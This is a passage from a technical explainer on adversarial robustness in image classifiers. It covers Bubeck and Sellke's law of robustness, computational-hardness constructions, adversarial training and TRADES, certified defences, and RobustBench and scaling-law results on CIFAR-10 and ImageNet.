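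For photographs, then, we need to know whether some small class of boundaries contains a good robust one. The theorems don't settle this, and they give no useful bound for the classes that current networks form. If a network can fit 50,000 images with any labels, its v is at least 50,000, and the bound of 60v/n exceeds 1 for a training set of that size. A useful guarantee would have to rely on something that narrows the choice of boundaries, such as the knowledge in the hypercube problem that φ copied one coordinate. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises steadily with more images, which suggests that photographs have such structure, since under an arbitrary rule it would have stayed near guessing.

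The best learned boundary may also be one that no single network in the class can represent. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote over adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would generalise better. Their proof requires each network to classify correctly every point within the perturbation budget of its own training images, which adversarial training achieves only approximately. The benefit would also depend on how often the networks make the same errors. A vote would correct errors like those from Nakkiran's attack, which fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer, but it would help much less against changes that reverse a feature all the networks rely on.

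## Does a robust boundary need a larger model or more computation?

A robust boundary may be too complicated for a small network to represent. It may also take too long to find, even when the training set contains enough information to determine it. Theorists have proved that both can happen in artificial problems, but it is much less clear whether either happens with photographs.

### The law of robustness

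A model usually needs about n parameters, or adjustable numbers, to fit n training examples, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the input dimension. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the model's score can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 and a typical input has length 1. Any model with p parameters that fits all the training labels must then have

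L ≥ σ √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the label noise, meaning how much the label varies among identical inputs. With about n parameters, L must be on the order of √d. To keep L constant as d grows, the model needs about nd.

The proof works by counting functions. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and f is a function chosen before seeing the data. To fit the labels, f has to be +1 at about half of the training inputs and −1 at the rest. Since f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the regions where it is +1 and −1 are at least 2/L apart. Under isoperimetry, almost every point is close to any sizeable set, so one of these two regions must have a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Every training input with that region's label has to fall in it, so the chance that f fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

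The probability that a class of N functions contains one that fits is therefore at most N × exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless ln N is at least nd/L². A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a class with ln N ≈ p, because nearly equal parameters give nearly equal functions. So p must be at least about nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke also describe a model that nearly reaches this limit. It puts a smooth bump at each training input, with the label as its height. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, so the model has n(d + 1) parameters. But random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so although this model is large and smooth, it gives almost every new input a score of zero and can't classify it.

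### How many parameters would real images need?

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 dimensions each, so nd is about 154 million. If the images effectively have only 20 dimensions, nd is 1 million. Bubeck and Sellke hope the law holds with such an effective dimension. They can show this for certain curved manifolds, but nobody knows whether photographs lie on one of them.

The estimate also depends on the label noise. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, σ² is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.04. The number of parameters needed for a given L is proportional to σ², so the estimate falls from 154 million to about 6 million. Without label noise, the law gives no limit. In Gilmer and colleagues' problem with two concentric spheres, for example, a model with one parameter can fit any number of examples by comparing each point's distance from the centre with 1.15. The law also doesn't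 apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on adversarially trained digit networks, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For 60,000 digits with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters.

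Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had robustly trained on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that there may be no robust ImageNet models simply because the networks are too small. Their estimate assumes that the data has an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite a measurement of about 40. Multiplying that by their count of 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range of networks that already existed.

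### Steep scores and close boundaries

A Lipschitz constant L can be misleading about how far the boundary is from the data. Doubling every score doubles L without moving the boundary. The law prevents this rescaling by requiring the scores to match labels of +1 and −1. A small L then guarantees a large margin, but the margin can also be large when L is large. Suppose the two classes sit at −1 and 1 on a line, and the score climbs from −1 to 1 between −0.001 and 0.001. Then L is 1,000, although the margin is as large as it can be.

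Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with the expected margin, the average distance from an input to the boundary. They call it class stability. Their theorem covers a finite class of N classifiers, with p = ln N at least as large as n, and again assumes isoperimetry. If a member of the class fits the training labels clearly better than any member can predict new ones, its expected margin is at most on the order of

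√(p/(nd))

when a typical input has length 1. With p ≈ n the expected margin can't be much more than 1/√d, and only p ≈ nd allows a constant one.

For networks with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues put an upper limit on the average gap between the top two scores divided by L, rather than on the expected margin. This quantity is never larger than the expected margin, so an upper limit on it doesn't limit the margin. But a network that stores each parameter in 32 bits belongs to a finite class, with ln N about 22 times the number of parameters. The first theorem applies to that class but gives a weaker limit.

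To compare the formula with measured margins, we take its unit to be about 13.9, the earlier estimate of how far a typical CIFAR-10 image lies from the average one. A network with 10 million parameters could have an expected margin of about 3.5, even without the factor of 22 and ignoring other constants. Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network had its boundary within 0.25 of 98 out of 100 images. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from most of those images without changing the network's design, so too few parameters can't explain why the boundary was so close after ordinary training.

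Von Berg and colleagues also tested how the margin changes with network size. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, each 128 to 2,048 units wide, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 only. Every network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. They estimated the margins with L2 attacks, which can overstate the distance, and recorded a distance of 2 when every attack failed.

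The expected margin generally rose with width. For the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, it then levelled off, with test accuracy at only about 50%. The widest of these networks has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd, so the law's limit with d = 3,072 cannot have stopped the rise. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the margin levels off as the networks approach the most accurate boundary they can represent.

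The eight-layer digit networks were an exception, because their margin at first fell as they got wider. The narrow ones needed up to seven epochs to reach 99% training accuracy, and the widest only two. When von Berg and colleagues trained all of them for seven epochs, the margin rose with width throughout, so the length of training matters as well as size. They also tried artificial Gaussian data, and when they made it more spread out, which weakens isoperimetry, the widest networks had smaller margins than narrower ones.

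These experiments are consistent with the law but barely test it, because the law sets a maximum for the margin, and a network can fall far below that maximum for other reasons.

### Other distributions and new images

The factor of d comes from assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops that assumption and proves a lower bound on L of order √(n/p) for any data in a bounded space. With p ≈ n, this bound no longer rules out a small L. The result is relevant to photographs because, in the measurements described earlier, isoperimetry limited robustness much less on real images than on idealised distributions. The paper also proves that L must grow at least like n^(1/d), whatever the number of parameters. For 50,000 images, n^(1/d) is about 1.004 when d = 3,072 and 1.7 when d = 20, so this second bound hardly restricts L.

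Bubeck and Sellke also assume that no parameter is enormous, because three-layer networks can otherwise violate the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks without this assumption, up to a logarithmic factor. This settles the conjecture that led to the law.

Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extended the law to four further settings:

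- log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and tails that can be heavier than a Gaussian's
- mixtures whose components concentrate to different degrees, where the average component matters and not the worst
- models with several outputs
- inputs that arrive in a sequence and depend on the one before

All four keep the rate close to √(nd/p) and still require label noise. Peter also cites a result showing that size alone is not enough, since models built on random features stayed non-robust however many parameters they had.

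None of this concerns robust accuracy on new images, and Bubeck and Sellke called the connection to it an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made a first attempt to establish that connection. An attack of length ρ can change a model's score by at most Lρ, so a smooth model that fits its training labels also has a low error on attacked training inputs. But its average squared error on new inputs can't be below σ². Suppose σ² is 0.04, the fit is perfect and Lρ is 0.1. The robust training error is then at most 0.1², or 0.01, while the robust test error is at least 0.04.

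But this gap comes from memorising noisy labels and would exist without an attacker. The guaranteed gap even shrinks as ρ grows, and in this example it disappears at Lρ = 0.2. As More and colleagues point out, the resulting limits on L don't involve the number of parameters. They therefore can't show whether larger models are more robust on new images.

### Boundaries too complicated for a small network

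Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that a network can need far more parameters to be robust on new inputs than on its training set. If the classes are well separated, a ReLU network can robustly classify all n training inputs of dimension d with nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.

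In Prach and Lampert's hypercube problem, the only robust clue is an arbitrary rule for the corners of a cube. In 23 dimensions, the problem has 4,194,304 corners and therefore 2^4,194,304 possible rules. A network design with p parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^(32p) of them, so it needs at least 131,072 parameters to be able to represent every rule. Each further dimension doubles this minimum, which reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ at 100 dimensions. Li and colleagues use a similar construction and reach a similar conclusion without limiting the precision of the parameters. They show that it holds even if the network is allowed a small share of errors.

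If the data lie on a manifold with k dimensions, the required size can still grow exponentially, but with k instead of d. Up to a constant, the lower limit for the hardest problems of this kind is

(s √(d/k))^(−k/2)

where s is the smallest L∞ distance between the classes. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured s ≈ 0.21, and an estimate cited earlier puts k at about 35. The expression in brackets is then about 2, and the limit is far below one parameter. It gives no information about CIFAR-10.

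Li and colleagues conjecture that networks have low robust accuracy on new images because they can't represent the right boundary. They acknowledge that real data may have structure that their worst cases lack. Prach and Lampert's networks kept improving with more CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that network size was not the main obstacle. Size began to matter with much larger sets of generated images.

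### Enough data, but too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They construct a problem where computation is the obstacle. The inputs look like a Gaussian cloud except along a few hidden directions, where the two classes follow different patterns. An extra coordinate reveals the label but is easy to alter.

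A number of examples proportional to d is enough to identify the hidden directions. But an algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages would need exponentially many averages. Most standard methods work this way, including stochastic gradient descent. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether anything similar holds for natural distributions.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. One class consists of random bits, and the other of the output of a generator that repeatedly takes square roots modulo the product of two secret primes and keeps one bit of each root. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart, but others can only guess. Again, an extra coordinate makes the unaltered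 inputs easy to classify.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the known efficient classifier for this construction can handle only a small, fixed number of altered bits, because it undoes an attack by trying every possible set of them. They repaired the construction with error-correcting codes, which can recover a message after many of its bits have changed.

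A simplified version shows how a learner can have enough data and still fail to find a robust classifier. Suppose a secret 128-bit key defines a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string, and that its values look random to anyone without the key. Each input starts with a bit that equals the label. The rest of the input encodes a random string and a check bit with an error-correcting code. The check bit is the function's value for that string in class A and the opposite value in class B.

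An attacker can erase the first bit with a single change. A classifier that has the key can still recover the string and the check bit and work out the label, even if the attacker changes many other bits. Each training example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so 140 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But if no method is faster than trying keys one by one, finding it could take 2¹²⁸ tries, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

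Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Any problem that has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn would provide a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, and so a basis for encryption. They would be very surprised if classifying photographs provided such a function. They suggest, optimistically, that when a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient way to learn it also exists but nobody has found it yet.

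The converse uses a strong definition of hardness, under which a single efficient attack must reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. CIFAR-10 at the usual budget doesn't meet this definition, because networks already reach about 71% robust accuracy. Removing the remaining errors could still be hard in a weaker sense that the converse doesn't cover, but nobody has proved that it is, or that it would take an exponentially large network.

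## How robust are the boundaries that present methods learn?

Training results are the best guide to how robust a learned boundary can be in practice. The public leaderboard RobustBench runs the same attacks on every network. In April 2026, its strongest CIFAR-10 network at an L∞ budget of 8/255 had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. For 20% of test images, therefore, the network's classification is correct but its boundary passes within 8/255 of the image.

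### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here L is the loss, f_θ is the network, and δ is the attacker's change to image x with label y. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). In the recipe of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, one training step works like this:

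1. Start from a random change to each image within the budget of 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from its original. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

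Ten attack steps are enough for a colour value to cross the whole allowed range, from −8/255 to +8/255. They also make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

If an altered image has crossed the boundary, the weight update raises the score of the correct class at that point, which pushes the boundary outwards. For a linear classifier, we can calculate the effect exactly. The worst L∞ change lowers the correct class's lead from |w·x + b| to |w·x + b| − ε‖w‖₁, so a weight is worth keeping only if it adds more to the lead than the attack can subtract through it. Training therefore reduces the weights on weak patterns, as in the best classifiers that Dobriban and colleagues derived.

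A faster version replaces the ten small steps with one large one. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to attacks with many steps while still resisting the one-step attack. A single step finds the worst change only if the loss is nearly linear within the budget, and the network can learn a loss that curves enough to make the step miss that change. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed this way in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs failed, and a small CIFAR-10 network reached 50.5% robust accuracy. In the paper's comparison, only a method with several attack steps did better, and it needed several times as much computation.

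### Penalising disagreement or curvature

TRADES separates accuracy from robustness in the loss:

loss on the clean image + β × largest disagreement between the predictions for x and x + δ

The first term favours a boundary that classifies natural images correctly. The second ignores the label and penalises a boundary that passes close to an image, whichever side the image is on. A larger β gives more weight to the second term but doesn't always increase robustness. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

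Paiton and colleagues measured a flatter boundary after adversarial training, but the flatness could be a side effect rather than a cause of robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors tested a closely related question in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019). They found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around an image. They then trained ordinary networks further with a penalty on that curvature, without training them to classify adversarial examples. The penalty compares the gradient of the loss at an image with the gradient a short distance away, in the direction that raises the loss.

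A quadratic approximation shows why reducing the curvature of the loss should help. With two classes, the loss at the boundary is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.10 and rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of L2 distance in the attacker's direction. The loss then reaches 0.69 after a distance of 0.14 if the curvature in that direction is 50, and after a distance of 1.2 if the curvature is zero.

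RobustBench lists a small network trained with this penalty at 38.5% robust accuracy, compared with zero for ordinary training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an adversarially trained network of the same design reached 44.3%. Directly reducing curvature therefore gives most of the robustness of basic adversarial training, which is good evidence that the shape of the loss affects robustness.

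Results from penalizing loss curvature are weaker evidence about the shape of the boundary. A linear classifier with large weights has a perfectly flat boundary, but its loss still curves sharply near it. A penalty on loss curvature prevents the loss from rising from low to high over a short distance, which is nearly the same as requiring a large margin. The second point at which the penalty measures the gradient is also much like a one-step adversarial example, so the method isn't entirely independent of adversarial training.

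### Boundaries with a guarantee

Attacks can show only that a network fails. Some methods instead prove that no change within the budget can alter the answer for a given image.

Prach and Lampert's networks, whose list of scores never moves farther than the input does, are called 1-Lipschitz in the L2 norm. Designers get this property by restricting every layer so that it can't stretch distances. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2 per unit of input distance, which gives

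guaranteed L2 margin ≥ (highest score − second-highest score) / √2

If the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.7, no change to the input shorter than 0.21 can alter the answer. Because the scores can't become steeper, training that widens the gap between them moves the boundary away from the data.

Randomised smoothing works with any network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability p, which must exceed one half, then

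guaranteed L2 margin ≥ σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Ford and colleagues used the formula σ × Φ⁻¹(p) to estimate the distance to a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, the same formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance, whatever the boundary's shape. Of all regions that contain a share p of the noisy copies, a half-space can lose the most when an attacker moves the image a given distance, and it still contains more than half of the copies until the move reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

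With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guaranteed margin is 0.58. But we have to estimate p by sampling. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 99.93%, which gives a margin of 0.80. A million copies would raise this to about 1.09 if they all agreed, but would take 100 times as much computation per image.

These guarantees are hard to extend to the usual L∞ budget. A change of 8/255 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74. Guaranteeing robustness to changes of that length with p = 99% would take noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, about three times the typical variation of the colour values themselves. RobustBench includes one network with a direct L∞ proof at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is only 44.7%. Its robust accuracy is between 32.2%, the proved lower bound, and 32.6%, its accuracy under the attacks.

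### Where the results stand

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 2019 | 83.1% | 38.5% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
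| Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million generated images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million generated images | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks also differ in size, so the extra images don't explain every difference. Carmon and colleagues originally reported 62.5%, but testing with AutoAttack lowered that figure by three points.

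Attacks designed for a particular defence can lower its measured robust accuracy further. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by removing small deviations of its internal signals from their average. It appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the 2024 network in the last row to 75.3%. An attack that replaced MeanSparse's abrupt steps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients cut this to 73.1%, below the unmodified network's score. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the RobustBench figure for MeanSparse fell from 44.8% to 42.3%, again below the unmodified network's score.

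The gain in robustness from Gonçalves and colleagues' module, which rescales a network's internal signals, depends heavily on the attack. The module raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% against 20 steps of PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% against AutoAttack.

RobustBench generally excludes randomised defences and those that run an optimisation for each input, because they often make gradients harder to follow without making the network much more robust. It makes an exception for defences that come with a proof of robustness. The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks tailored to a defence and records the lowest robust accuracy found.

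Two results outside the leaderboard are higher. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a vision transformer. This type of network splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a transformer of the same design reached 86.1% robust accuracy.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of the leading CIFAR-10 network with one that compares an image's internal representation with a centre for each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang designed an attack for this defence that also tries image changes found by attacking smoother versions of it. But the layer computes part of each class centre from the batch of images being classified, so the answer for one image can depend on the others. No other group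 has yet confirmed the gain with its own attack.

On ImageNet the usual L∞ budget is 4/255. The highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard in July 2026 was 62.1%, for a network with MeanSparse, tested under AutoAttack alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already reached 71.0% under AutoAttack with a billion-parameter network trained on about a billion images from the web. They kept the computation manageable by training first on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images in the first stage cut computation by about three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

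### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate an ordinary network would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks from RobustBench with the most accurate ordinary network on each dataset and with ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below best ordinary network | Points below similar design |
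|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because that network may also have a better design or more training data. Comparing them with ordinary networks of similar design can understate the loss, because many of the robust CIFAR networks trained on extra images, while the figures for ordinary networks often come from older papers that used only the original ones. About half of the design matches are approximate, though all the ImageNet ones are exact.

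These averages include networks from as early as 2018. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 average 5.9 points below the best ordinary network, and the ten most robust on ImageNet average 13.1 points below. The gap has therefore become fairly small on CIFAR-10 but remains large on datasets with more classes.

### Generated images and robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks overfit more than ordinary ones. Robey describes the usual pattern, called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, then falls as training continues. Common remedies are to stop training at the peak or to use softer labels, which train the network to be less than completely certain.

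Robey attributes the problem partly to the objective. The attacker in adversarial training maximises the loss, but the change with the highest loss need not cause an error. Suppose one change gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The model still answers correctly, with a loss of 0.92. Another change that gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50 causes an error, although the loss is lower, at 0.80. In Robey's version, the attacker instead maximises the lead of a wrong class over the correct one. Robey reports that this removes robust overfitting.

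Training on millions of generated images, so that the network rarely sees the same one twice, has raised robust accuracy more than any other remedy. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images used to train one vision transformer. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD. With 90% generated images, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness in this network was therefore due to a shortage of varied training images. The effect is probably smaller for convolutional networks, which need less data than transformers.

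The generators behind the leading CIFAR-10 results learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so their images contain no new observations. The original photographs must therefore hold more information about a robust boundary than direct adversarial training extracts. The generator's assumptions about how images vary also seem to help by narrowing the choice of boundaries. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images alone, and it still reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

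### How far would more computation go?

Bartoldson and colleagues used such images in 2024 to measure how robustness grows with scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Lower image quality raises both B and E. The fit also predicted the results of training on two sets of generated images that they had left out.

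According to the formula, the best way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at nearly the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large. Earlier researchers used networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as the previous leader, but with a network less than a third as large, and gained about one point of robust accuracy. Their largest run achieved the 73.7% that led the leaderboard.

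The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the largest run in the study. The prediction is therefore a very long extrapolation, and converting the fitted loss to robust accuracy adds further uncertainty because the loss mixes performance on clean and altered images. The formula also describes only one family of convolutional networks trained in one way.

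No later result comes close to 90%, so none tests the plateau. Wu and colleagues' transformer gained a little over one point. Training its smaller version for three times as many passes through the data helped about as much as making it larger. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues beat the previous record by 11.4 points through scaling.

Larger models may also need less computation relative to their size to become robust, at least in text classification. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computation needed to bring an attack's success rate on spam classifiers below 10%. This computation grew roughly as the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. The attacks changed text, so the exponent may not apply to images.

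### What accounts for the remaining errors?

Some attacks within the budget may change what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team tried to classify those images and averaged about 64% accuracy, compared with about 89% on the original versions. If they would also have recognised every altered image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

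That agreement may be partly a coincidence. Three people on one team are a small sample, and about a third of their errors would have occurred without any attack, because some CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise. The attacks also targeted the network, so humans might do worse against changes designed to fool people.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few of the four people could recognise them confidently. For about 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so in those cases the budget allows too large a change to the image.

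This also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument from the distances between photographs. People can stop seeing a horse in an altered photograph even if it doesn't match any existing photograph of another class, so the distance at which an image's meaning changes can be much smaller than half the distance between photographs.

A better definition of "small change" would still leave most of the errors. The network also misclassified 1,902 altered images that people could recognise, or 19% of the test set. Leaving out the invalid images raises its robust accuracy only from 73.7% to 79.5%. Even 79.5% could be too high, because when the strongest attack makes an image unreadable, another change within the budget may still fool the network and leave the picture clear.

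By human judgment, the boundary is in the wrong place for those 19%. The gains from generated images suggest that better use of data could correct it for some of them, while the modest gains from larger networks suggest that size alone would help less. Flattening the loss has not been enough either, since the curvature penalty gives less robustness than adversarial training.

A network with 100% robust accuracy could still classify images differently from people, because the perturbation budget covers only a small region around each photograph. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) distinguishes robustness from human-like classification in a study of adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Two networks can agree on every image within the budget and still place their boundaries very differently outside it.
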